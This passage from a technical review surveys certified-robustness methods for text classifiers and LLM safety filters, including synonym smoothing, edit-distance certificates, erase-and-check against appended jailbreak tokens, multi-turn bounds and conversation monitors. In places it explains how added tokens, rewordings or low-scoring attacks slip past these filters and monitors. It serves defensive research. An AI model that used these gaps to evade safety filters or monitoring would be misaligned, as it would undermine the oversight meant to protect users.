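Some recent work in this line still uses small networks. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, train LSTMs and convolutional networks to respond smoothly to changes in the embeddings. They report a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% on classifying questions by topic. This figure measures how often the network withstood one particular attack on 1,000 questions it had classified correctly. Its accuracy on the full test set was 63.3%, so the attack result corresponds to about 57% of all questions. None of these figures is a certified accuracy.

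*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies smoothing to GPT-3.5 through its public interface. A language model first shortens the text to its most important words. The method then makes 1,000 copies, replaces random words with synonyms, groups the copies by meaning and takes a vote within the largest group. The certificate gives the number of words an attacker could change without changing the answer. This number averaged 1.58 for film reviews, 3.51 for news articles and 1.16 for school mathematics problems.

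There are reasons to treat these numbers with caution. The certified radius applies to the shortened text, and changing a word could also change which words the language model keeps. The bound also depends on how often a visible change alters the answer. The proof defines this factor as a worst case, but Wang and colleagues replace it with the observed vote share, which they justify by assuming independence. Finally, the proof assumes that two texts become identical once the method replaces every word that differs between them. But "film" and "picture" have different synonyms, so their replacements may differ too.

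The input set is also a problem, because the formal definition of the radius allows any replacement word, including ones that are not synonyms. Changing "good" to "bad" in a review, or 3 to 5 in a mathematics problem, counts as one changed word. If the certificate holds for such a change, it proves that the model gives the same answer to an input with a different meaning. Tramèr and colleagues found the same error in certified image classifiers.

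Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, also count changed tokens and use no synonym set. They call their method "semantic" smoothing, but the word refers to the editable part of a prompt. They hide random tokens in that part from Llama-3, an open-weight language model, and decide by vote whether to refuse. The success rate of one type of attack fell from 84.2% to 1.2%.

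However, the condition for their certificate is too weak as printed. It requires the lead to exceed 1 - 2P, where P is the probability that a copy contains none of the changed tokens. Suppose a prompt has ten editable tokens and each copy shows four. One changed token then appears in 40% of copies, so P = 0.6 and any positive lead satisfies the condition. But if those 40% all switch from the majority to the minority, a vote of 55% to 45% becomes 15% to 85%. Under the argument behind SAFER, the lead would have to exceed 2(1 - P), which is 80 percentage points in this example.

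Smoothing now also extends to filters that read text and images together. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider cases such as memes, where a harmless caption and a harmless picture can be harmful together. They show that separate certificates for the text and the image do not combine into a joint certificate, and they derive one that covers changes to both.

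### What belongs in a synonym set

A synonym set should exclude changes such as "good" to "bad", but ordinary embeddings are a poor guide to which words are synonyms. Networks learn them from the contexts in which words occur, and opposites often occur in similar contexts. Counter-fitting corrects for this. It uses lists of known synonyms and antonyms to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Jia and colleagues take the eight nearest words in a counter-fitted space, up to a maximum distance. Ye and colleagues accept any word with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. Huang and colleagues use a paraphrase database and require the same part of speech.

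Counter-fitting doesn't remove every bad candidate. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) lists 30 replacements for "on" from a counter-fitted space. They include "about" and "onto", which fit some uses of the word, but also "circa", "days", "throughout" and the French "sur". A stricter threshold would remove some of these candidates, along with some real synonyms.

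Whether one word can replace another depends on context, which no threshold on single words can capture. "Movie" is a good replacement for "film" in a review but not in "a thin film of oil", and SAFER's sets depend only on the word. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the permitted synonyms turned "fails loudly in execution" into "fails aloud in execution". When testing, Jia and colleagues also use a language model to reject replacements that make the text much less likely. This checks fluency, so it can still accept a replacement that changes the meaning. For example, "the exam was easy" is as fluent as "the exam was hard".

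Small differences also add up. One attack on Jia and colleagues' network changed 15 words in a review, turning "looked very cheesy" into "seemed supremely dorky". To limit this drift, they compare every replacement with the original word and don't allow a replacement to be replaced in turn. They found that if such chains were allowed, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary would end up in a single group that contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

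If a substitution changes the meaning, a model may be right to change its answer. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) tested a language model that graded student answers and found that synonym substitution reduced its reliability more than typing errors or added words did. In some of the cases examined, the model marked an answer wrong because the new word had changed the answer's meaning or made it ungrammatical. A test that counts every changed grade as a failure would penalise the model for these decisions.

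The choice of synonyms can also decide whether a certificate exists. In the three-word example, adding "tedious" with a score of -1.0 to the options for "slow" lowers the worst case to -0.1, and the certificate disappears even though the classifier hasn't changed. Anyone judging a certificate therefore needs to see the synonym sets. Jia and colleagues rely on an earlier study in which people judged that texts altered by successful attacks with similar substitutions kept their original label. This evidence is useful but covers only texts that an attack found, not combinations that people chose deliberately to change the label.

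### Testing linguistic phenomena instead

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, argue that even a perfect synonym set would test too little. A certificate for "the movie was good" may cover "the film was nice", but it cannot cover "an enjoyable thriller", because word-by-word replacement cannot turn the first sentence into that phrase. They propose "semantic robustness", which tests whether a model copes with a linguistic phenomenon such as negation. A rule generates new texts from an original, and their correct labels may differ from the original's. The model passes if its average performance on the new texts is at most a small amount τ below its normal performance.

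La Malfa and Kwiatkowska tested negation, mixed sentiment and sarcasm with templates such as "This [genre] movie is not [very] [bad]". Small networks with about 90% accuracy on ordinary film reviews scored between 40% and 48% on negation, which is worse than guessing. Interval training brought no consistent improvement. One type of network's accuracy on negation rose from 38% to 50%, while another's accuracy on mixed sentiment fell from 47% to 29%. The interval training used norm balls around embeddings, so the result may not apply to training on synonym sets. BERT had no robustness training but scored 79% on negation and 70% on mixed sentiment, which they attribute mainly to its extensive pretraining.

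Their criticism about coverage is correct. Someone trying to get a harmful request past a filter can rephrase the whole sentence, and a certificate for word substitutions doesn't guarantee that the filter will catch the new wording. Jia and colleagues call robustness to substitutions "necessary (but not sufficient)" for understanding language.

Word substitutions still have two advantages. First, the input set is exact, so a proof can cover its worst case, whereas semantic robustness as defined here is an average. A model that handles 90% of negated sentences may pass a test of semantic robustness, but an attacker needs only one sentence from the other 10%. Second, failures can be recognised as mistakes without a theory of meaning. For example, one normally trained network classified a review containing "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but classified it as positive when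 "discovered" replaced "found".

The two approaches can be combined. Interval bounds require only a finite list of options for each position and one correct label for all the combinations, so the options need not be synonyms. A negation template with a word list in each gap meets both conditions, so a verifier could look for its worst case instead of its average. Someone would still have to choose the label, which is not always obvious. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's template gives "This horror movie is not very boring" a positive label, but many readers would probably call it lukewarm.

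## Proving robustness to character and token edits

A certificate for word substitutions does not cover a text with one word added or removed. Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, counts these changes too, because it is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. A certificate with radius r in edit distance covers every string within r edits of the original. A radius of 5 is hard to interpret without knowing the unit, which may be a byte, a character, a token or a word.

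### Why insertions and deletions break fixed-length proofs

The interval proofs of Jia and colleagues use one box of allowed words for each position in the text. For "the film was good", the second box might contain "film", "picture" and "movie". Adding "overall" at the front moves every word one position later, so "the" falls in the second box and "good", now the fifth word, has no box. In *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) say that earlier interval methods handled only replacements because they assumed a fixed length.

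The same restriction applies to proofs that use Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings of equal length differ, such as Wang and colleagues' certificate for large language models. Hamming distance can also be large when the edit is small. Moving the first word of a 100-word text to the end takes one deletion and one insertion, but it can change the word at all 100 positions. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) includes a proof that edit distance never exceeds Hamming distance for strings of equal length. An edit-distance certificate therefore covers everything that a Hamming certificate of the same radius covers, and more.

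### The random-deletion certificate

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) removed the restriction with a form of randomized smoothing that makes copies of the input and deletes each symbol in each copy with probability p. The classifier labels each copy, and a label's score, s, is its share of these votes. The smoothing only deletes symbols, but the certificate covers insertions, deletions and substitutions, because random deletion can remove whatever the attacker changed.

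Suppose an attacker substitutes r symbols. The proof compares the votes on the two texts:

1. The symbols that the attacker left alone form a string that both texts contain.
2. In a copy of the original, random deletion removes all r of the affected symbols with probability p^r. Only a random part of the shared string is left.
3. The same happens to a copy of the altered text, with the same probability. Each shortened copy of this kind is equally likely to come from either text, and the classifier gives it the same label both times.
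4. The other copies of the original have a total share of 1 - p^r. At worst, all of them voted for the label and none of their counterparts do.

The score after r edits is therefore at least

s - (1 - p^r) = s - 1 + p^r

Insertions and deletions change the length and need a longer calculation, but Huang and colleagues prove that the same bound holds for any mixture of r edits. With two labels and a threshold of 0.5, the label cannot change while the bound stays above 0.5. The certified radius is the largest whole number r that satisfies

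r ≤ log(1.5 - s) / log p

For a score of 0.95 and p = 0.9, the right-hand side is log 0.55 / log 0.9 = 5.67, so the certificate covers 5 edits. After five edits the score is at least 0.95 - 1 + 0.59 = 0.54, while a sixth lowers the bound to 0.48. Substitutions are the worst case. With the same score, the certificate covers 6 edits if they are all insertions and 21 if they are all deletions.

The deletion rate also puts a ceiling on the radius. Even a unanimous vote (s = 1) certifies only log 0.5 / log p edits, which is 6 when p = 0.9. A larger radius requires a classifier that works on less of its input. Huang and colleagues tested this on malware detection, where a network reads a program file as a string of bytes:

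| Deletion rate | Accuracy | Median certified radius | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | none | none |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes | 6 bytes |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes | 68 bytes |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes | 138 bytes |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes | 692 bytes |

At a 99.5% deletion rate, the network receives one byte in 200 and still classifies most files correctly, probably because large files contain redundant evidence. The median radius is close to the ceiling in every row, so the deletion rate limits these certificates more than uncertainty in the vote does. But 137 bytes is about 0.06% of a typical file in the test set.

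### CERT-ED and AdaptDel

Text has far fewer symbols to spare. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) applies random deletion to whole words and trains RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer, on the shortened texts. It also extends the proof to more than two labels by using the top label's lead over the runner-up. To certify r edits, this lead must be at least 2(1 - p^r), which is SAFER's condition with 1 - p^r as the share of copies that can change their vote. With p = 0.9, a vote of 70% against 20% certifies 2 edits. Each certificate takes 5,000 copies and has a 5% chance of error.

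The median radius was 2 words for news topics (AG-News) and film reviews (IMDB), 6 for spam and for one collection of unreliable news, and 8 for satirical news, whose articles average 385 words. Smoothing reduced accuracy by 0.2 to 5.2 percentage points. Certified accuracy falls quickly as the number of edits grows, which the median does not show. In a later test of the method on AG-News, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports a certified accuracy of 84.7% for one edit, 75.2% for two, 60.3% for three and 14.5% for five. The paper also proposes a check that needs one run of the model, instead of thousands, to decide whether to certify a text. It certified 66.3% of the news items correctly against one insertion. However, its guarantee is an average over many inputs, of which it wrongly approves at most a chosen share, such as 5%, so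 it gives no assurance about any particular text.

A fixed deletion rate suits texts of one length. Deleting 90% of the words leaves 23 in a 230-word review but only two in a 20-word review. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the rate as texts get longer. Its basic method deletes 95% of a 460-word review, which again leaves 23 words. The rate never falls below a set minimum. A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and searches for the number of remaining words that gives each group the largest radius.

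This complicates the proof because inserting a word now also changes the deletion rate, so a shared copy is no longer equally likely to come from both texts. The change in its probability depends only on how many words it retains. The proof assumes the label's votes came from the copies whose probability falls most, and checks every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions up to the radius.

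The table gives each method's ordinary accuracy, followed by its mean certified radius in words.

| Task | No smoothing | CERT-ED | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, five ratings | 69.3% | 58.6%, 0.75 | 57.0%, 0.99 | 56.2%, 0.77 |
| IMDB film reviews | 93.5% | 88.3%, 2.35 | 88.0%, 2.86 | 88.1%, 2.77 |
| Spam | 98.0% | 97.8%, 5.03 | 97.7%, 6.25 | 96.9%, 12.35 |
| Unreliable news | 99.2% | 98.2%, 4.94 | 97.9%, 5.65 | 95.1%, 10.69 |

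Adapting the deletion rate more than doubles the radius for spam but does little for film reviews, although both kinds of text average about 230 words. This is probably because a spam email contains many signs that it is spam, so a tenth of its words is usually enough to classify it, whereas a review's verdict may depend on one adjective or one "not". Deleting more words enlarges the radius for reviews but lowers accuracy. When the minimum deletion rate rose from 50% to 95%, AdaptDel's mean radius on IMDB rose from 0.34 to 4.26 words, and its accuracy fell from 94.6% to 85.3%.

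### LipsLev and the change per edit

LipsLev, a method by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, certifies robustness without voting. It calculates an upper bound G, called a Lipschitz constant, on how much one edit can change the correct label's lead over any other label. The certified radius is the lead divided by G, rounded down. If the lead is 2.7 and G is 1, the lead is still at least 0.7 after two edits, so the radius is 2.

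The method works on small convolutional networks, which apply the same weights to every short stretch of characters and add up the results. The network represents a text as a sequence of vectors, so LipsLev uses a version of edit distance for vectors. Replacing a vector adds the distance between the old and new vectors to the total, and inserting or deleting a vector adds its length. One character edit changes the embedded text by at most a fixed amount under this measure, and each layer multiplies that change by at most a factor that depends on its weights. G is the product of the fixed amount and the layers' factors. During training, the network divides each layer's output by that layer's factor, which keeps G at 1 or below.

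On AG-News, the best of these networks had an ordinary accuracy of 74.80%. Its certified accuracy was 38.80% for one character edit and 13.93% for two. Trying every single edit, up to 85,686 per text, showed that the true robust accuracy for one edit was 62.07%, so the bound failed to certify more than a third of the robust texts. But LipsLev was much faster, taking 0.0097 seconds per text, compared with about 29 seconds for the exhaustive check and 32 for an adapted interval method, which certified only 29.10%. The LipsLev certificate also has no sampling error.

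These radii are not comparable with CERT-ED's, because replacing a single word can take many character edits. LipsLev also does not extend to current language models as it stands. Unmodified transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and a tokenizer groups characters before they reach the network, so the proof would also need a limit on how much one character can alter the tokens. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of such methods, still calls edit distance a "principled foundation" for applying them to language models. That is fair as a description of the mathematics, since edit distance is exact and handles text of any length.

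### How edit distance departs from meaning

Consider three sentences from film reviews:

- "I would recommend this film to anyone who likes thrillers."
- "I would not recommend this film to anyone who likes thrillers."
- "If you enjoy thrillers, this film is well worth your time."

The second sentence reverses the meaning of the first by changing one word, while the third, a faithful paraphrase, is nine words away in a sentence of only ten.

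Suppose a random-deletion classifier with p = 0.9 labels the first sentence positive with a score above 0.6. One edit can lower the score by at most 0.1, so the classifier provably labels the second sentence positive too. This happens because deletion removes "not" from 90% of the copies. The certificate is valid even though the label is wrong, as with the invariance examples that Tramèr and colleagues found inside certified norm balls. A single character substitution can also reverse a sentence's meaning, turning "the water is now safe" into "the water is not safe".

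The certificate also wrongly excludes the paraphrase in the third sentence, because at this deletion rate it can cover at most 6 edits, no matter how high the score. Changing the radius cannot fix both errors, since a radius of 1 already includes the reversal and a radius of 8 still excludes the paraphrase. Excluding paraphrases is a bigger problem for longer texts. Rewording a 100-word message throughout can easily take dozens of edits, and the largest mean radius in the table above is about 12.

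The number of texts a certificate covers can therefore mislead. For spam, the median AdaptDel+ certificate covers at least 10^72 texts, compared with 10^38 for CERT-ED. But these counts allow any word from a vocabulary of about 50,000 at any position, so almost all the texts are nonsense, and few are rewordings a person would write. In the AdaptDel paper, Huang and colleagues call edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

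It is less clear whether training for robustness makes models worse at noticing negation. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) trained models to resist synonym substitutions and tested them by adding or removing negations, such as changing "I can do it" to "I can't do it". When models judged whether two questions were duplicates, those that resisted synonym substitutions better also missed more negations. There was no significant effect when they judged whether one sentence follows from another. The training used SAFER, not random deletion, so the result is only indirect evidence here.

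### Tasks that suit edit certificates

An edit certificate is useful when a few edits rarely change the correct label and the system will face only a few edits. Typos usually satisfy both conditions. A radius of 2 words covers every possible misspelling of any two words, so nobody has to list likely errors in advance. Topic classification is also a good match, because "the minister did not resign" is as much a political story as "the minister did resign". Spam filtering is similar. In one example from the CERT-ED paper, an attacker evades an ordinary classifier by inserting two words into an email, and the certificate for that email covers three edits.

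The method also works on sequences that are not language. *Certified Circuits* (2026) applies the formula from the worked example to the data researchers use to find a "circuit", the part of a network responsible for some behaviour. The certificate shows that a component's place in the circuit does not depend on a few data points.

The second condition holds only partly for malware. Many attacks alter a file step by step, so each additional edit takes the attacker more effort. Small changes are a threat to existing tools. When Huang and colleagues ran a widely used set of detection rules, fewer than 128 bytes triggered 83% of the matches, so an attacker could evade most rules by editing those bytes. Their own classifier had a certified accuracy of 91% for edits of up to 128 bytes. But attackers can make larger changes, and four of the six published attacks they tested went well beyond the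 certified radius.

The researchers also moved the decision threshold to favour the malicious label, because attackers want malware to look harmless and have little reason to do the reverse. The median radius for that label rose as high as 582 bytes with no loss of accuracy. Favouring the malicious label also reduces the damage from wrong certificates. Keeping that label on a harmful file that a few edits have broken does little harm, but a large radius around a harmless file could force the classifier to accept a version with harmful code inserted.

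## Certifying a filter against text added to harmful prompts

Certificates for sentiment or topic labels protect every label equally. A safety filter that screens a language model's prompts has a narrower task, which is to keep flagging a harmful prompt after someone adds text to it. The added text can be longer than the prompt and need not look natural, so a synonym set or a small edit-distance radius would not cover it. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) designed a certificate for this case in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*.

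### How erase-and-check works

Their method, erase-and-check, can be built around any existing filter. For text added at the end of a prompt, it has four steps:

1. Choose d, the largest number of added tokens that the certificate should cover.
2. Run the filter on the prompt as received.
3. Erase the last token and run the filter again, then erase the last two tokens, and continue up to d.
4. Flag the prompt if the filter flagged any of these versions.

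For example, suppose the filter flags "Write a phishing email", every word is one token, and d is 4. Someone sends "Write a phishing email blue chair seven". Erase-and-check runs the filter on all seven words, then on the first six, five, four and three. The four-word version is the original request, so the filter flags it.

The general proof is that when someone adds at most d tokens to the end of a prompt, one of the erased versions is the original prompt. So if the filter flags the original, erase-and-check also flags the altered prompt.

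The argument holds for any choice of added tokens and any kind of filter. If the filter's answers are partly random, erase-and-check is at least as likely to flag the altered prompt as the filter is to flag the original. This guarantee is proven, although Cheng and colleagues group erase-and-check with defences that are "merely empirical".

Erase-and-check labels a prompt harmful if the filter flags even one version of it, so its certificate covers more added tokens than a majority vote would. Kumar and colleagues show that a vote over the same versions could cover at most d/2 added tokens, because versions that still contain some of the added text may all pass the filter. With d = 20, the vote covers at most 10 tokens and erase-and-check covers 20. Huang and colleagues had already favoured the malicious label likewise in malware detection, by moving the threshold.

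### The number of checks

The proof also works for text inserted elsewhere, as long as erase-and-check tries every position. Harmful prompts in the paper's test set average 16 tokens. The table shows how many times the filter runs after someone adds 4 or 20 tokens to a prompt of that length, with d set to the number added. In the formulas, n is the length of the prompt including the additions.

| Position of the added tokens | Filter runs | 4 added (n = 20) | 20 added (n = 36) |
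|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | d + 1 | 5 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 1 + nd - d(d - 1)/2 | 75 | 531 |
| Scattered anywhere | number of ways to erase up to d of n tokens | 6,196 | about 55 billion |

If the added text is one block, the number of filter runs grows roughly in proportion to the prompt's length. A 1,000-token prompt needs 19,811 runs to cover a block of up to 20 tokens. If the added tokens are scattered, the running time quickly becomes prohibitive. Using DistilBERT, a small pretrained transformer, as the filter, Kumar and colleagues measured an average of 0.32 seconds per prompt for up to 2 scattered tokens, 4.59 seconds for up to 4, and 28.11 seconds for up to 6.

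A faster variant runs the filter on a random sample of the erased versions. In a test with up to 20 tokens added at the end of prompts, checking 30% of the versions caught over 90% of the altered prompts. The variant has no comparable guarantee, because the sample includes the original prompt only about 30% of the time.

### Certified accuracy and wrongly flagged prompts

The proof guarantees that the certified accuracy of erase-and-check on harmful prompts is at least the filter's accuracy on the same prompts without added text. This lower bound is the same for every d, and measuring it doesn't require generating attacks.

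Kumar and colleagues tested two filters on AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful requests. The first was Llama 2, an open-weight language model that they instructed to answer "harmful" or "not harmful". It labelled 92% of the requests as harmful. The second was DistilBERT, which they trained on 400 of the requests. It correctly labelled all of the other 120. Without erase-and-check, adding 20 deliberately chosen tokens was enough to make the DistilBERT filter miss every harmful prompt.

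A filter that flags everything would have a certified accuracy of 100%, so the figure means little without the share of safe prompts that pass. For text added at the end, about 97% of safe prompts passed with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. With blocks of up to 30 tokens, DistilBERT still passed 98.3%, wrongly flagging 2 of 120 prompts. Llama 2's accuracy fell faster, and the researchers tested it only on blocks of up to 12 tokens.

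More checks give the filter more chances to flag a safe prompt by mistake. If each version of a safe prompt had an independent 0.1% chance of being flagged, erase-and-check would flag 2% of safe prompts after 21 checks and 41% after 531. Real errors overlap because the versions are similar, so the totals would be lower. To reduce these mistakes, Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT on fragments of safe prompts, labelled as safe, and told Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" when a request was too short or incomplete.

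Better training cannot remove one kind of false alarm. "Write a phishing email warning for our staff" is a reasonable request, but erasing its last four words leaves "Write a phishing email". If the filter flags the shorter prompt and d is at least 4, erase-and-check must also flag the longer one. The certificate then guarantees a wrong answer, as happened with the certified image classifiers that Tramèr and colleagues tested. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also notes that 20 added tokens can turn a harmful query into a safe one.

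The reported accuracy on safe prompts hardly tests this problem. The researchers got these prompts by asking ChatGPT for safe and useful ones. A typical example is a question about the life of Marie Curie, no part of which resembles a harmful request. A better test would use safe prompts that contain a harmful prompt.

The guarantee also does not cover changes that make a safe prompt look harmful. Kumar and colleagues consider such attacks unlikely because users have no reason to get their own requests rejected, but other people might have a reason to get those requests rejected. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) reports that altered images can make filters flag harmless content.

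### What the proof leaves to data

The proof starts from a harmful prompt that the filter already recognises. The definition of "harmful" and the rate at which the filter recognises harmful prompts both come from outside the proof. In these experiments, a request is harmful if it is on the AdvBench list, and the recognition rate comes from a test on a sample. Even for prompts like those in AdvBench, 120 correct answers out of 120 are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 2.5%, at 95% confidence.

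For other prompts, the miss rate could be much higher. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten publicly available filters. The most accurate one overall scored 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks but only 33.8% on new ones, possibly because the public prompts had been in its training data. Young's tests include attacks, so 33.8% is not an estimate for plain harmful requests. But the drop suggests that certified accuracy measured on a well-known list may not hold for requests that people write later.

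A reworded request lies outside the input set. Erasing tokens can undo an addition, but it cannot restore a word that someone replaced or deleted. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) describes such certificates as conditional, because their guarantee holds only for the kind of change they assume. If the filter recognises the reworded request, the proof applies again with the new wording as the original. Covering every rewording would require a filter that recognises them all, and the proof does not help anyone build one. Some researchers try to cover rewordings by verifying a filter over regions of its internal representation instead.

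Randomized smoothing can cover a few replaced tokens. Chen and colleagues require the filter to flag only a small share of the copies, rather than a majority. On AdvBench, their certificates for a filter based on OpenAI's GPT-4o covered an average of 2.02 changed tokens anywhere in the prompt, far fewer than a typical rewording changes. For a filter based on Llama-3-8B, they covered an average of 6.41 tokens at the end of the prompt.

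### Filters for text and images together

In May 2026, Delattre and colleagues applied their joint certificate for text and images to LLaVA-Guard, a filter that reads both. The adversary can add tokens to the text and change the image by a limited ℓ2 distance. A text-image pair counts as harmful if LLaVA-Guard judges it unsafe under a written policy. The policy lists categories such as weapons and targeted hate, and under it the filter should answer "Safe" if the intent is ambiguous.

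The test pairs came from Hateful Memes, a public collection. The researchers kept 400 pairs that LLaVA-Guard flagged when given the text and image together but not when given either one alone, so the unmodified filter counts as correct on all of them. By contrast, the 92% for erase-and-check takes into account harmful prompts that the filter missed. If LLaVA-Guard is wrong about a meme, the certificate shows only that the filter would make the same mistake after any change the certificate covers.

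The smoothed filter adds noise to the image and randomly replaces some of the added tokens. It flags a pair if the probability that LLaVA-Guard flags a noisy copy exceeds 0.0046%, or about one in 22,000. The low threshold makes it easier to certify that a harmful pair stays flagged, but a harmless pair passes only if LLaVA-Guard almost never flags a noisy copy of it.

The averages here cover the 100 or so pairs for which at least one of the methods compared gave a useful certificate. The joint method covered an average of 3.07 added tokens, which fell to 0.33 tokens if the adversary could change tokens anywhere in the text. With one added token, it covered an average image distance of 3.76, compared with 3.99 for a certificate that allowed no change to the text. Larger changes to both text and image are harder to certify, and certified accuracy was 38% with three added tokens and an image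 distance of 0.5. Each certificate took about 500 seconds on a high-end graphics processor.

### Several turns of conversation

Erase-and-check can screen every message in a conversation, and its guarantee does not weaken over time if the filter always gives the same answer to the same text. However, the guarantee does not cover a request that becomes harmful only when several messages are read together.

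*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, August 2026) proposes safety bounds for whole conversations, which apply to the model's replies, not to an input filter. The simplest bound multiplies the guarantees for each turn. If each turn of a 20-turn conversation stays safe with a probability of at least 90%, whatever the adversary does within the limits, then all 20 turns stay safe with a probability of at least 0.9^20, or about 12%.

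To improve on this, Liu and colleagues group similar conversation states into clusters and use separate guarantees for staying in a cluster and for moving to another. In their example, staying is safe with a probability of 98%, and moving is safe with a probability of 70%. The bound for a 20-turn conversation with three moves is then 0.98^17 × 0.7^3, or about 24%.

Their experiments use 150 AdvBench requests and allow up to five character edits to each user message. A reply counts as unsafe if it contains a listed keyword and no listed refusal phrase. This test misclassifies some replies. Over five turns, the reported bounds range from 0.28 for Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model, to 0.55 for GPT-4o. Over ten turns, they fall to 0.08 and 0.32.

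These figures are better read as estimates than as certificates. The theorems require the worst case over every state in a cluster and every permitted message, but the researchers estimate the probabilities from 100 samples per cluster. A confidence interval accounts for chance in the sample, but it does not rule out a rare message that the sample missed. The results are also inconsistent with the printed formula for the final bound, which combines the clusters with a second property called safety persistence. The formula multiplies the cluster bound by a factor of at most 1 for every move, so the combined bound can never exceed the cluster bound. For Llama 2 over five turns, however, Liu and colleagues report a combined bound of 0.36 and a cluster bound of 0.34.

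*Breaking the Assumptions* also examines a different kind of guarantee, for monitors that follow a conversation. Such a monitor scores how suspicious each turn is, keeps a running total and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. CUSUM, a standard rule of this type, has the shortest possible worst-case delay in detecting a change for a given rate of false alarms. The theorem is connected to harm through the scores, which it assumes drift downwards in ordinary conversations and upwards once an attack begins. This assumption can be tested on recorded conversations, but the theorem doesn't cover attacks whose scores stay in the ordinary range.

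## Drawing regions of similar meaning in embedding space

Synonym sets, edit distance and added tokens all define an input set as changes to a string, so none of them covers a request reworded from scratch. Some researchers instead verify a region of embedding space, where sentence-embedding models are trained to put sentences with similar meanings close together. If every phrasing of a question were in one region, a proof that a filter recognises everything in that region would also cover phrasings that nobody has written yet.

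*ANTONIO* (Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to the legal requirement that a chatbot identify itself as a machine when a user asks, citing a 2018 California bill and the EU's AI Act. For the chatbot to comply, the part of the system that recognises the question would have to be right every time, but people can ask it in countless ways, such as "Are you a robot?" or "Am I speaking with a person?"

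Their data come from R-U-A-Robot, a public collection of 6,800 sentences. Of these, 2,720 call for the chatbot to disclose what it is, 3,400 do not, and 680 are unclear. In their later experiments, the researchers add the unclear sentences to the first group because an unnecessary disclosure does little harm, so the filter should recognise 3,400 sentences in total.

A pretrained transformer turns each sentence into 384 numbers, which the tool reduces to 30. A small two-layer classifier then predicts whether the sentence asks about the chatbot's identity, with about 93% accuracy. The proofs cover only this classifier, as in the safeNLP benchmark, which grew out of this work. In the intended design, the classifier screens messages before they reach a large language model and sends those it flags to a rule-based system.

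### Small balls around single questions

The simplest approach, taken from image verification, is to draw a norm ball around each question's embedding. Casadio and colleagues call the result "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless", because a ball small enough to verify probably contains no other sentence's embedding.

In *NLP verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) tested this with two measures. Verifiability is the share of regions for which a verifier completes the proof. Generalisability is the share of other sentences with the same meaning whose embeddings fall inside at least one region. To estimate generalisability, they automatically generated 144,500 variants of the questions, for example by adding typos, dropping words or changing the tense.

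The table shows results for a classifier without robustness training. The verifier, ERAN, is incomplete. The balls use the ℓ∞ norm, so they are cubes.

| Region | Average volume | Regions verified | Variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube around each question, radius 0.005 | 10^-60 | 88.67% | 1.95% |
| Cube around each question, radius 0.05 | 10^-30 | 0.00% | 38.47% |
| Box around each question and its altered versions | 1.3 × 10^-30 | 1.80% | 47.67% |
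| One box around all the questions | 7.6 × 10^-11 | 0.00% | 50.91% |

The radius has such a strong effect because the space has 30 dimensions. Multiplying the radius by 10 multiplies the volume by 10^30, so the larger cube is much more likely to contain a point the classifier gets wrong.

The researchers repeated the test on questions people had posted online, where the task was to recognise requests for medical advice. ERAN verified almost 98% of the small cubes, but these contained only 10 of 11,209 variants, so a proof for such a cube gives hardly more assurance than running the classifier on the original question.

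### Boxes built from paraphrases

The method in the third row of the table uses altered versions of a question to decide how far the region extends in each direction. For "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?", the tool generates six versions, such as "Can u tell me if you is a chatbot?" The region is the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all seven sentences. Other boxes use only typing errors, or rewordings of the whole sentence by a language model.

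A box usually includes a lot of space far from any of the sentences. The convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains them all, would include less, but the time to compute it grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Casadio and colleagues instead rotate the coordinate axes to follow the directions in which the sentences vary most.

For example, suppose four paraphrases have the embeddings (0, 0.2), (0.2, 0), (1.8, 2) and (2, 1.8). The smallest box around them with sides parallel to the axes is a square with an area of 4. It includes the corner (0, 2), which is far from all four points. A box aligned with the line y = x can enclose the same points in a narrow strip with an area of 0.72, which excludes that corner.

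The shape of a region affects how many variants it contains and how easy it is to verify. The boxes around altered questions have about the same volume as the cubes with a radius of 0.05, but they contain more of the variants. Marabou, a complete verifier, proved 11.69% of the boxes and 1.79% of the cubes.

The 47.67% in the table counts variants inside any box, verified or not, so the proofs cover a much smaller share. The variants also come from the same questions the researchers drew the boxes around, so the figure does not measure what share of independently written questions would fall inside a box.

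### Training on the regions

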